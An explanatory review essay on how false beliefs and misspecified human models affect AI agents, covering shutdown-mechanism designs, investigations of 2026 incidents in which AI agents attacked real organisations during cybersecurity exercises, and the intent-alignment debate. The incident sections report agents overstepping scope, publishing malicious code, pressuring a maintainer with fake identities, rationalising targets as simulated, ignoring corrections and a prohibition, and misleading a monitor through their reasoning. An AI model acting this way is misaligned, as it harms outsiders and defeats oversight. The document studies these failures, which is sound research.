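If f and g differ, R may differ from R\* however much data the agent has. Most methods assume that people choose optimally, or optimally with random noise. Skalse and Abate expect that no realistic model of people will be exactly right, except perhaps in narrow domains, so they ask which errors matter.

Some mistakes about what an operator wants don't change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. An agent that assumes a certain level of noise in her choices infers that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee. An agent that assumes twice as much noise infers a difference of 2. Both conclude that she prefers tea, and if all her other preferences are scaled up in the same way, both agents rank every plan in the same order. Milli and colleagues found that a wrong noise level also makes no difference to a robot that acts on the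 preferences that best fit the orders it receives. It can, however, mislead a robot with the optimal policy, which also weighs the orders against its prior beliefs.

Other errors grow. Suppose a person would be equally happy with a restaurant meal tonight or a concert in fifty days, and she discounts the future by 2 percent a day. On the day of the concert, it is worth 2.75 meals to her. An agent that assumes she discounts the future by 1 percent a day infers that the concert is worth 1.65 meals. If the agent then has to choose between the concert and two meals for the same evening, it picks the meals, although she would prefer the concert.

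In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure errors in the reward by their effect on how the agent ranks policies, because two reward functions can be almost identical numerically but rank options in opposite orders. For example, one might give tea 0.001 and coffee 0, while the other gives tea 0 and coffee 0.001.

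A false belief about a person's circumstances can have the same effect. If a shopper buys expensive milk because the cheap milk has sold out, an agent that thinks both were on the shelf will wrongly infer that she prefers expensive milk. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Freedman and colleagues in which errors about which options were available were sometimes catastrophic.

People may also not know yet what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning which of several options is best for her. If the robot assumes that she already knows, it mistakes her experiments for preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that even a person who learns well may not reveal everything she wants. If she soon stops choosing inferior options, her choices show which option is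 best but reveal little about how she ranks the rest, and an assistant needs that ranking when the best option is unavailable.

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings rather than their choices, and raters can be wrong about what they are rating. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes gave good ratings to the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened rather than what did happen.

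Suppose that an evaluator gives 10 points for a grasp and takes off 2 for each unit of energy. She thinks she sees a grasp that used one unit, so she gives 8 points. If r₁ is the value of a grasp and r₂ that of a unit of energy, the agent learns that

r₁ + r₂ = 8.

Her rating of the first video fits values of 10 for a grasp and −2 for a unit of energy, but it also fits 8 and 0. She gives −2 to a second video, in which she sees one unit of energy used without a grasp, and this rules out 8 and 0. Lang and Forré prove that the evaluator's values can be determined exactly from her ratings if her beliefs across all the videos cover every combination of features that can really occur. But their method needs an accurate model of her beliefs. If she had noticed that the hand missed the ball and was rewarding it for getting close, the agent would wrongly attribute her points to a grasp.

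Errors about the state of the world are easier to bound when the agent's model of the person is right. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers people who compare pairs of episodes and are more likely to prefer the one with the higher total value. Because the comparisons depend on totals, the damage depends on the agent's average error over an episode, so a brief large error does limited damage. But this result assumes that the formula linking people's values to their answers is correct, an assumption Skalse and Abate question.

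### Richer models and tests for missing ones

One response is to give the agent more possibilities to consider. The travel assistant would have obeyed if wheelchair access had been on its list, and Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few. Lang and Forré make a similar argument about evaluators. Nobody can list everything a real evaluator notices, but a richer model of the evaluator can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings then leave no ambiguity. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, but their theoretical paper doesn't test this.

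An agent could also learn how people err, instead of relying on a fixed assumption about their errors. This is difficult because people don't pursue their goals optimally and nobody knows exactly how they fall short, as discussed in an interview with Shah about one such attempt (AXRP, 2020). More flexible models of human error also allow more sets of values to fit the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. Richer models therefore help most with features that designers can name, such as wheelchair access, and less with how people reason.

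Another response is to test the model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues have their robot obey its first ten orders. After each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed that order had it been the only one given. A robot with the right features nearly always would have, so if the answer is often no, the model is probably missing something. In that case, the robot obeys every later order too. In simulations, this improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen them for the others.

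Carey shows how an agent with a wrong world model can pass the test when it shouldn't. Suppose an agent regards archiving files and deleting them as the same action, "clearing". It watches its owner archive files and gets a perfect score by predicting every time that she will clear them, but then it takes over and deletes everything.

Developers can also test a reward model without knowing the right answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts, to find cases where a reward model reverses its preference between two replies when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A reversal proves that the model is wrong under at least one of the wordings. But a model that is wrong in the same way under every wording will pass the test.

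### Deference that doesn't depend on the estimate

Since every test can miss something, Carey wants a shutdown mechanism that works even when the agent is wrong about the human. If engineers force the agent in his example to obey the off button, the human can order the safe act every time and shut down any agent that disobeys. A sound agent then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. Carey recommends a small module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

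The agent must also have no reason to get around the module. A faulty agent may avoid situations in which the button works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a sound agent would then shut down too and get nothing done. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, *indifference*, which adjusts the agent's rewards so that it has no preference about whether shutdown happens. Carey tests a simple version that gives the agent as much reward for shutting down as it expected to get by continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even trivially.

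*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of Nate Soares and colleagues' criteria for accepting correction in every environment where it can switch itself off or tamper with its rewards. The paper instead gives the agent several objectives in strict order, with safety first. Suppose an agent believes it would earn a task reward of 54 by disabling its off switch and 1 by leaving the switch alone. If keeping the switch adds a bonus of 20, the agent still disables it, because 54 is more than 21. If keeping the switch ranks strictly above the task reward, no estimate of that reward can outweigh it.

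Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe an assistant that tries to increase a person's ability to control her environment, rather than estimating her goal. That ability is useful for many different goals. Such an assistant would tend to leave old backups alone even without knowing whether anyone needed them, because deleting them takes away an option. But if it wrongly believed that another copy existed, it would not expect the deletion to take away any option.

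Ranked objectives have a similar weakness. They stop a mistaken estimate of the operator's wishes from overriding the off switch, but the agent still uses its world model to predict which actions would disable the switch. An agent tidying a server could shut down the program that receives the shutdown command because the agent mistakenly believes that nothing uses that program.

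## Testing whether false beliefs explain harmful acts by AI agents

Suppose an agent tidying a server stops the program that receives its shutdown command. Its owner wants to know whether the agent made a mistake or meant to avoid being shut down. The act looks the same either way, and the agent's account may be wrong. But the owner can restore the server, tell the agent what the program is for, and let it start the task again. If a false belief about the program caused the act, the agent should now leave the program running.

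In 2026, researchers ran this test on AI agents that had attacked real people and organisations during cybersecurity exercises, often while writing that their targets were simulated.

### What a correction can show

The harmful act came from P(u, m′), the planner P applied to the objective u and the mistaken model m′. The test replaces m′ with the true model, m\*, and keeps u and P the same. Two agents described earlier both delete the backups, one because it underestimates the chance of harm and the other because it cares too little about the harm. If the owner tells both agents the true chance, only the one that underestimated it stops.

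A correction can also fail because it is too weak. If an agent deletes the backups whenever it puts the chance of harm below 0.001, a correction that raises its estimate from 0.0005 to 0.0009 will not stop it. Or the agent may not believe what the owner tells it. Conversely, if the agent takes "somebody needs those backups" as an order to stop, it would stop regardless of what it had believed before. So an experimenter needs to know what the agent believes after the correction as well as what it does, but the agent's statements are usually the only evidence of its beliefs.

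Partly correcting the agent's false belief also tests its values, by the same threshold arithmetic. If the agent attacks when it thinks there is a 5 percent chance the target is real, it treats the harm to a real target as less than 19 times the gain from attacking a simulated one. If it attacks at 50 percent, it treats the harm to a stranger as smaller than the gain from finishing the exercise.

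### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems during these exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Its evidence was that the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

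Anthropic withdrew this explanation on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. By then its researchers had replayed the incidents with altered evidence, questioned the models partway through and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models had shown recklessness, meaning a readiness to pursue a task even when this could do harm, as well as "biased reasoning", which this report calls motivated reasoning.

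In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the results that the agent had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79 percent of the results to be real. The agent had labelled three results, about 1 percent, as real. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

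This comparison exaggerates the bias a little, because the separate instances had to answer a question that nobody asked the agent. But even when the agent took a position, it called the evidence simulated more than sixty times as often as real.

The agent also had some reason to expect a simulation, since its instructions ruled out internet access and the exercise network really was artificial. If an honest reasoner starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each real-looking result is twice as likely on a real network as in a simulation, fourteen such results would bring the odds to about even. The agent took roughly 1,900 actions. However, this arithmetic assumes that a simulation would sometimes look different from a real network. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same results as the real one, so no result could count against it. Mythos 5 often reasoned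 this way, taking signs of reality as signs of an elaborate simulation. Anyone who reasons like this has to ask whether somebody would build such a replica for an exercise. The agent never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

The agent's stated beliefs also changed suspiciously late, after it had committed itself to publishing the package. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the commitment, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published the package, around action 1,400. Later, after the software condensed the agent's long history into a summary, the share jumped back to about 40 percent. The facts about the internet had not changed, so the agent's accumulated context must have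 influenced its answers.

The agent's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its ordinary answers, but in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. Whenever it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or cut back its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the chance of a real target at 5 percent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent when the researcher asked why it was going ahead anyway, although it had received no new evidence.

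### Adding evidence that the target is real

To test whether Mythos 5's beliefs affected what it did, Anthropic edited the results that the agent had just received and let it continue for five turns, with another Claude model simulating the outside world. In about 11 percent of unedited replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, the agent said that the target might be real. This rose to 88 percent when the researchers added signs of a real system. But the agent went on to act outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time whether they added signs of a real system, signs of a simulation, or nothing. When the replays started earlier in the transcript, the rate was between 74 and 89 percent whatever they added.

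If the agent's doubts had guided its actions, a rise in them from 11 to 88 percent should have reduced the attacks. One reply is that an agent can write that a target *might* be real without believing that it is. The data give this some support. When asked at the end of the replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the agent said so in 10 percent of answers without signs of reality and 17 percent with them, a difference that could be chance. The signs may have prompted a passing remark more often than a change of mind. Even so, an agent that cared about outsiders would slow down once it noticed that the target might be real. In one replay, Mythos 5 wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that it seemed to have reached either the real service or a very complete simulation of it.

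A plain statement worked much better. The researchers added one line to a result, saying that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. The agent then never took the original action, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So whether its targets are real makes some difference to what Mythos 5 does. But it behaves like an agent that stops only when it is nearly certain they are real, which makes sense only if the agent gives very little weight to harming outsiders.

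The agent may instead have treated the line as an instruction. Another experiment shows how instructions affect it. The researchers replayed moments near the harmful acts and inserted a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55 percent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40 percent when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder gave the agent the same information each time, and if that information had corrected a false belief, its effect should not have fallen by more than half within three turns. Anthropic calls this decline a "momentum effect" and also saw it in the other two models it studied in depth.

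### A mistake about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 was given an exercise about a fictional company. After failing to find the hidden data there, it came across a real business with a nearly identical name and attacked it in four separate runs. The model knew that this company was real. When Anthropic asked whether the target was a real operating company, it said yes in 89 percent of its answers. But in 75 percent it also said that it had authorisation, usually on the theory that the company had an arrangement with the organisers.

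So correcting this model meant telling it about permission. The table shows its results beside those of the other two models. The starting points, the number of turns and the acts counted differ between models, so the rates can only be compared within one model.

| Model | What the researchers added | Replays in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | signs of a real system | about 45% |
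| Mythos 5 | a plain statement that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | a neutral opening to its reasoning | 86% |
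| Research model | an opening stating that the target was real | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior didn't change when it was given evidence about a fact it already had right, but did change when it was given evidence about the fact it had wrong. The false-belief explanation predicts this pattern, and Opus 4.7 fits it best of the three models. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had told the model only that no arrangement existed. The notice and the note also forbade access, so an obedient agent would have stopped even if it had never considered whether it had permission.

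Opus 4.7 seems to have hardly considered whether it was allowed to attack. Its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays. When the researchers asked who exactly had authorised the attack and whether that covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. The question contained no new facts, and the model could have asked it of itself. On average, it also put a 25 percent probability on the target being an unrelated company. At those odds, attacking is worthwhile only to an agent that counts the harm as less than three times the gain. A careful agent would check who owned the system first.

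The fourth case, from January 2026, is harder to judge. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it got into an outside party's machine. In its reasoning, it treated the machines as part of the exercise 87 percent of the time and never questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic has not run altered replays of this case, so nobody knows whether correcting its belief about the machines would have stopped it.

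### A belief that decided the act

After its target went offline, Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems that it believed were other competitors' targets, and got into one of them. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

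Anthropic then replayed the moment and found less reason for reassurance. The model stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays, which ran for up to ten further actions. If its chance of stopping were the same and independent in every stretch of ten actions, it would have a 43 percent chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

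The researchers then wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves, and the belief they wrote into it determined whether the model stood down. The model stood down in every replay when the opening said the target was real, and in none when it said everything was simulated. With a neutral opening, it stood down in 14 percent of replays, so interrupting the model had a small effect by itself.

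The fault was in how the model reached the belief. While investigating, it labelled 31 percent of its findings as signs of a real system and 38 percent as signs of a simulation. A separate instance that saw the findings one at a time judged 66 percent of them to be signs of a real system. When the researchers replayed the whole investigation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

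Other replays suggest that the pressure to finish the task caused this bias. When the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. When it received only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked its current targets, but it always began to search for others that might be simulated. It wouldn't knowingly attack a real system, but it kept looking for a reason to think that its target was simulated. Unlike the risk-sensitive boat's estimate, its estimate was biased towards the answer that let it continue the task.

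### Sixteen corrections and a prohibition

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

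In August, AISI couldn't tell how far the agent had believed it was in a test. In its notes, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas". But Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent as concluding, while it carried on, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine."

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this question experimentally in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, software regularly replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words, for example changing "personas" to "people". They then added up to 16 corrections, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the agent continue in a simulated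 environment for up to 50 turns. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of correction, from none to all 16. Separately, they asked the model about the situation.

After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 corrections in place. If the true rate of continuing were below about 89 percent, 25 out of 25 replays would rarely show this result. The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the agent still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

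This is the strongest evidence against the false-belief explanation, because the corrections changed the agent's answers but not its actions. However, the edits were artificial. The corrected summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so the agent had to reconcile a plan with facts that contradicted it. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that limits on a task usually arrive in the instructions, not in a summary, and they counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Continuing after a prohibition is still unacceptable, but these features of the test make it hard to say how often an agent would do so in ordinary work.

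Mythos 5 had also broken a rule in the original instructions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes ten runs in which the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. The agent tried that route anyway in seven of them. This is weaker evidence, since the agent may have correctly guessed that the rule was a mistake.

### Answers that don't match actions

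Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. But this mismatch between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

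Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of the replays in which the model attacked. In the others, the agent may not have thought about such harm until somebody asked, even if it knew enough to recognize it. So a mismatch doesn't have to mean that the agent lied in its answers or ignored what it knew.

When Mythos 5 gave reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, they were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is as likely with a real maintainer as with a simulated one. In 34 percent, it argued that an exercise must have a solution, so the route it had found must be the intended one. This assumes that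 the task was an exercise, which is what it set out to prove. In 12 percent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although the date was correct.

All the invalid arguments the researchers observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also called the maintainer simulated more and more often as its attack went on. Another AI model reviewed what the agent had seen in 25 of these replays. It found that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays and supported a link in only one.

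### Early and late corrections

Anthropic examined the same incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results of Anthropic's replays. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started early in the transcript. This fell to 13 percent when the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, it stopped by itself 2 percent of the time, and 5 percent of the time when the researchers edited the transcript to show that it was dealing with real developers.

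Anthropic suggests that the reason is momentum, meaning that a thought about harm can keep the agent from starting, but facts about harm hardly slow it down once it has started. A difference between the early and late edits could also explain the result. The early edit put a concern about harm into the agent's own reasoning, while the late one changed what the transcript showed about the people it was dealing with. The research model stood down every time its reasoning opened with the truth, even though it was more than a thousand actions into its run. So whether a correction becomes part of the agent's reasoning may matter more than when it arrives. Researchers could test this by making both kinds of edit both early and late in a run.

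### One hundred simulated challenges

One incident can't show how common the behaviour is. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why they held back when they did:

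| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
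| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it identified obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might attack. Opus 4.8 reached its reasoning limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its score may be too low.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 89 percent of runs, the model correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so a false belief can't explain its attacks in those runs. AISI still recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 also stated that its targets were simulated, but they were real. An agent that attacks whenever it believes its targets are simulated will attack real targets when it mistakes them for simulated ones.

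Anthropic had found a similar dependence in its own simulated exercises, where an automated examiner tried to bring out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In about three quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the systems and the people were real.

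The newer Claude models did better in both evaluations, but the two organisations disagree about the reason. Anthropic thinks that better training contributed. It trained a variant of Mythos 5 on more tasks that teach a model to respect limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this variant averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the unfinished model that both came from. This is good evidence that training can reduce the bias. It doesn't show that training accounts for the whole improvement, because the newer models also suspect more often that someone is testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of AISI's runs. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, and AISI says that it can't separate this effect from the effect of training.

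### Weighing the explanations

*Honest error* explains part of what happened. Many training tasks are simulations, so a model may learn to expect one. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused a reckless, dishonest or risky act on the ground that the environment was simulated, which was true in training. A model trained this way could sincerely make the same assumption on the real internet. Honest error explains Opus 4.7's behavior fairly well, since its mistake was about permission. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of the danger when a researcher challenged it, or why it continued after 16 corrections.

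*Motivated reasoning* explains why the errors are convenient for the agent, and why the research model gave up so readily when its instructions allowed it to. But an honest agent that strongly expects a simulation would also err consistently in one direction. A sharper test would reverse the incentive by giving the agent a task it can complete only if the target is real. An agent that merely expects simulations should keep calling the target simulated, while one that favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task should start finding arguments that the target is real. Järviniemi and colleagues think training may favour models whose conclusions help them finish tasks, but they call their evidence for this indirect because they have little information about how the companies train their models.

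*Indifference* fits Mythos 5's attack rate, which stayed near 45 percent whatever evidence it received. On five occasions, Mythos 5 also noted in its reasoning that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though none of these steps was itself harmful. Mythos 5 was not completely indifferent, because the plain statement stopped the original attack and the prohibition stopped 22 of 25 attacks. It may give harm to outsiders some weight, but far too little.

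*Momentum* explains why reminders wear off and why late corrections have so little effect, but it can't explain why the agent first chose its course. Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package after about 70 actions, when it was admitting in most of its answers that real people might suffer.

Several of these causes can act together, and they probably did for Mythos 5. The research model is the clearest example of motivated reasoning, because the task influenced its stated belief and that belief determined what it did. Opus 4.7 made a careless mistake that one good question could have corrected.

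All these judgements rely on what the models wrote, which may differ from what they believed, if "belief" is the right word. Anthropic tried to look beyond the written text with a tool that turns a network's internal activity into sentences. Of 234 actions for which Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, 44 came with an internal signal that it was real. In 4 percent of 2,430 answers in which the model denied any harm, the tool produced descriptions of the model rationalising. But the tool's descriptions can be made up, and a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text the model was writing. Anthropic regards the results as weak evidence.

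A false belief in a model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor supervising it. Anthropic uses a second AI model to look for dangerous behaviour in transcripts. When this monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it accepted the false belief that the environment was simulated and flagged only about 1 percent of the agent's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always help, though. The monitor caught the research model only because that model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing.

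## Whether alignment can be split from capability

Many researchers divide the problem of making AI safe into alignment, which means building an AI that tries to do what people want, and capability, which includes giving the AI accurate beliefs about the world. If the two are independent, alignment researchers can leave fixing an agent's false beliefs to the people who make AI more capable.

### The well-meaning assistant

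Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares such an AI to a human assistant who does her best for her employer. She may misunderstand an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or not realise that her employer would mind it. She may also build an unaligned AI by accident. Christiano still counts her as aligned because his definition concerns her motives. Teaching her more about the world would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned.

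The same applies to mistakes about what her employer wants. If she buys apples because she thinks he likes them, but he prefers oranges, she is still trying to do what he wants. She should also try to judge whether to ask him first, given how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be, but she can get that wrong too.

Christiano kept the definition narrow partly because he thought the problems it leaves out were less urgent and needed different techniques. He admits the definition is "extremely imprecise". Nobody has worked out exactly what it means for an AI to try to do something, or how to define what a person wants. In terms of the policy P(u, m), intent alignment is mainly a condition on the objective u, while capability covers the world model m and the skill of the planner P.

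### Motivation and competence

In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah described this as dividing the problem into *motivation* and *competence*. Researchers had usually divided it into *definition* and *optimisation*, which meant writing down exactly what the AI should achieve and then building something that achieves it. Shah gave several reasons for preferring Christiano's division. He could easily imagine a person who sincerely wanted to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals. Christiano's division also leaves room for the AI to ask questions as it works. Research that modelled AI systems as perfect maximisers had produced mostly negative results.

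Shah's most important reason was that a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong definition may exploit exactly the part that is wrong, with very bad results. An AI with good motives and limited competence will also make mistakes, but he expected them to be small and much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that builds an unaligned successor.

Whether an agent's mistakes stay small depends on its task as well as its motives. They stay small when a boat's engine is 10 percent stronger than the agent believes, but not when the agent deletes backups. Shah's argument must therefore also assume that a well-motivated AI will recognise irreversible acts and avoid them.

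### Urgent problems on the competence side

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, found the division useful but denied that all the urgent work concerns motivation. An AI could sincerely want to help people and still damage their values. It might give them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or make a moral argument that is persuasive but wrong. Competence would also include helping people understand their own values and protecting them from manipulation by other AIs. Dai worried that researchers would neglect these problems if they thought only motivation was urgent.

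Shah replied that a well-motivated AI should easily realise that it ought to help people work out their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact acts until they had done so. Dai answered that helping is much harder than realising one should help. He also doubted that an AI could tell which acts are high-impact before it knows what people value. For example, someone who thinks settling space would cause enormous suffering might regard any money not spent on preventing it as a permanent loss.

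Shah then suggested a looser test, under which the AI asks for approval before doing anything that people would find crazy. Employees have a similar sense of what to check with their manager. The test partly answers Dai, because the AI needs only a rough knowledge of people to apply it. But it misses harms that don't look strange in advance, such as the harm done by a persuasive false argument.

Much of the disagreement was over rough numerical estimates. Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance of clearly superhuman AI within about 20 years, and that alignment failures would then destroy perhaps 20 percent of the future's value, an expected loss of about 0.3 percent per year. He guessed that work on how people's values change was about a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. Dai thought the dangers from alignment failures and from changes in people's values were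 comparable, each above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived that soon. Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest which problems matter most.

Dai also doubted that anyone could solve motivation and competence separately and then combine them. Suppose engineers solve motivation by building a perfect imitation of a helpful person, and add competence by letting it question a superintelligent oracle. The imitation then carelessly asks a question that sets the oracle working towards a destructive end. Shah called this a failure of competence, since the imitation meant well. Christiano said the combined system isn't aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions, so on his account incompetence in a well-motivated part can make the whole system misaligned.

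### Good intentions and a catastrophic plan

Vanessa Kosoy argued that an agent's mistakes can be as sophisticated as the agent. In her example, an AI called Alpha wants to help its user. Beta, a malicious superintelligence outside our universe, simulates Alpha's situation. Alpha concludes that it is probably inside a simulation, where some irreversible act would help the user. If Alpha is in the real world, the act serves Beta and is catastrophic for the user.

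The threshold is calculated as in the backups example. If the act gains the user 1 in a simulation and loses her 99 in the real world, Alpha goes ahead whenever it thinks the chance that it is in the real world is below 1 percent. Alpha's values are exactly right, and all the damage comes from its world model.

Shah thought this would be surprising in a system trained to accept correction. He said it would be hard to call Alpha intent-aligned if it could predict that the user would object. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not predict an objection, because the user would approve in the world Alpha thinks it inhabits. The real user might also approve if somebody had manipulated her.

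Shah also pointed out that Kosoy's own approach depends on a similar assumption. She wants to prove a bound on an agent's regret, averaged over its prior beliefs, and this bound protects the user only if those beliefs are suitable. An intent-aligned agent with the same prior might be safe too. Kosoy accepted this, but said that the safety would then come entirely from the assumption about the prior. She is right that good motives alone wouldn't be enough, though Shah had never claimed that they would prevent every kind of failure.

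Shah's other reply was practical. Suppose you have to say whether 21 coin tosses will come up mostly heads, and you can build one of two machines to help. One is easy to build but has a 1 percent chance of misreporting each toss. The other makes no errors, but you have only a 50 percent chance of finishing it in time. The easy machine gives the wrong answer about 3 percent of the time. If you rely on the perfect one, you are wrong 25 percent of the time, because you have to guess when it isn't ready. Shah compares intent alignment to the easy machine. If the comparison is fair, it is a good reason to work on intent alignment first, but not a reason to expect the remaining errors to be small.

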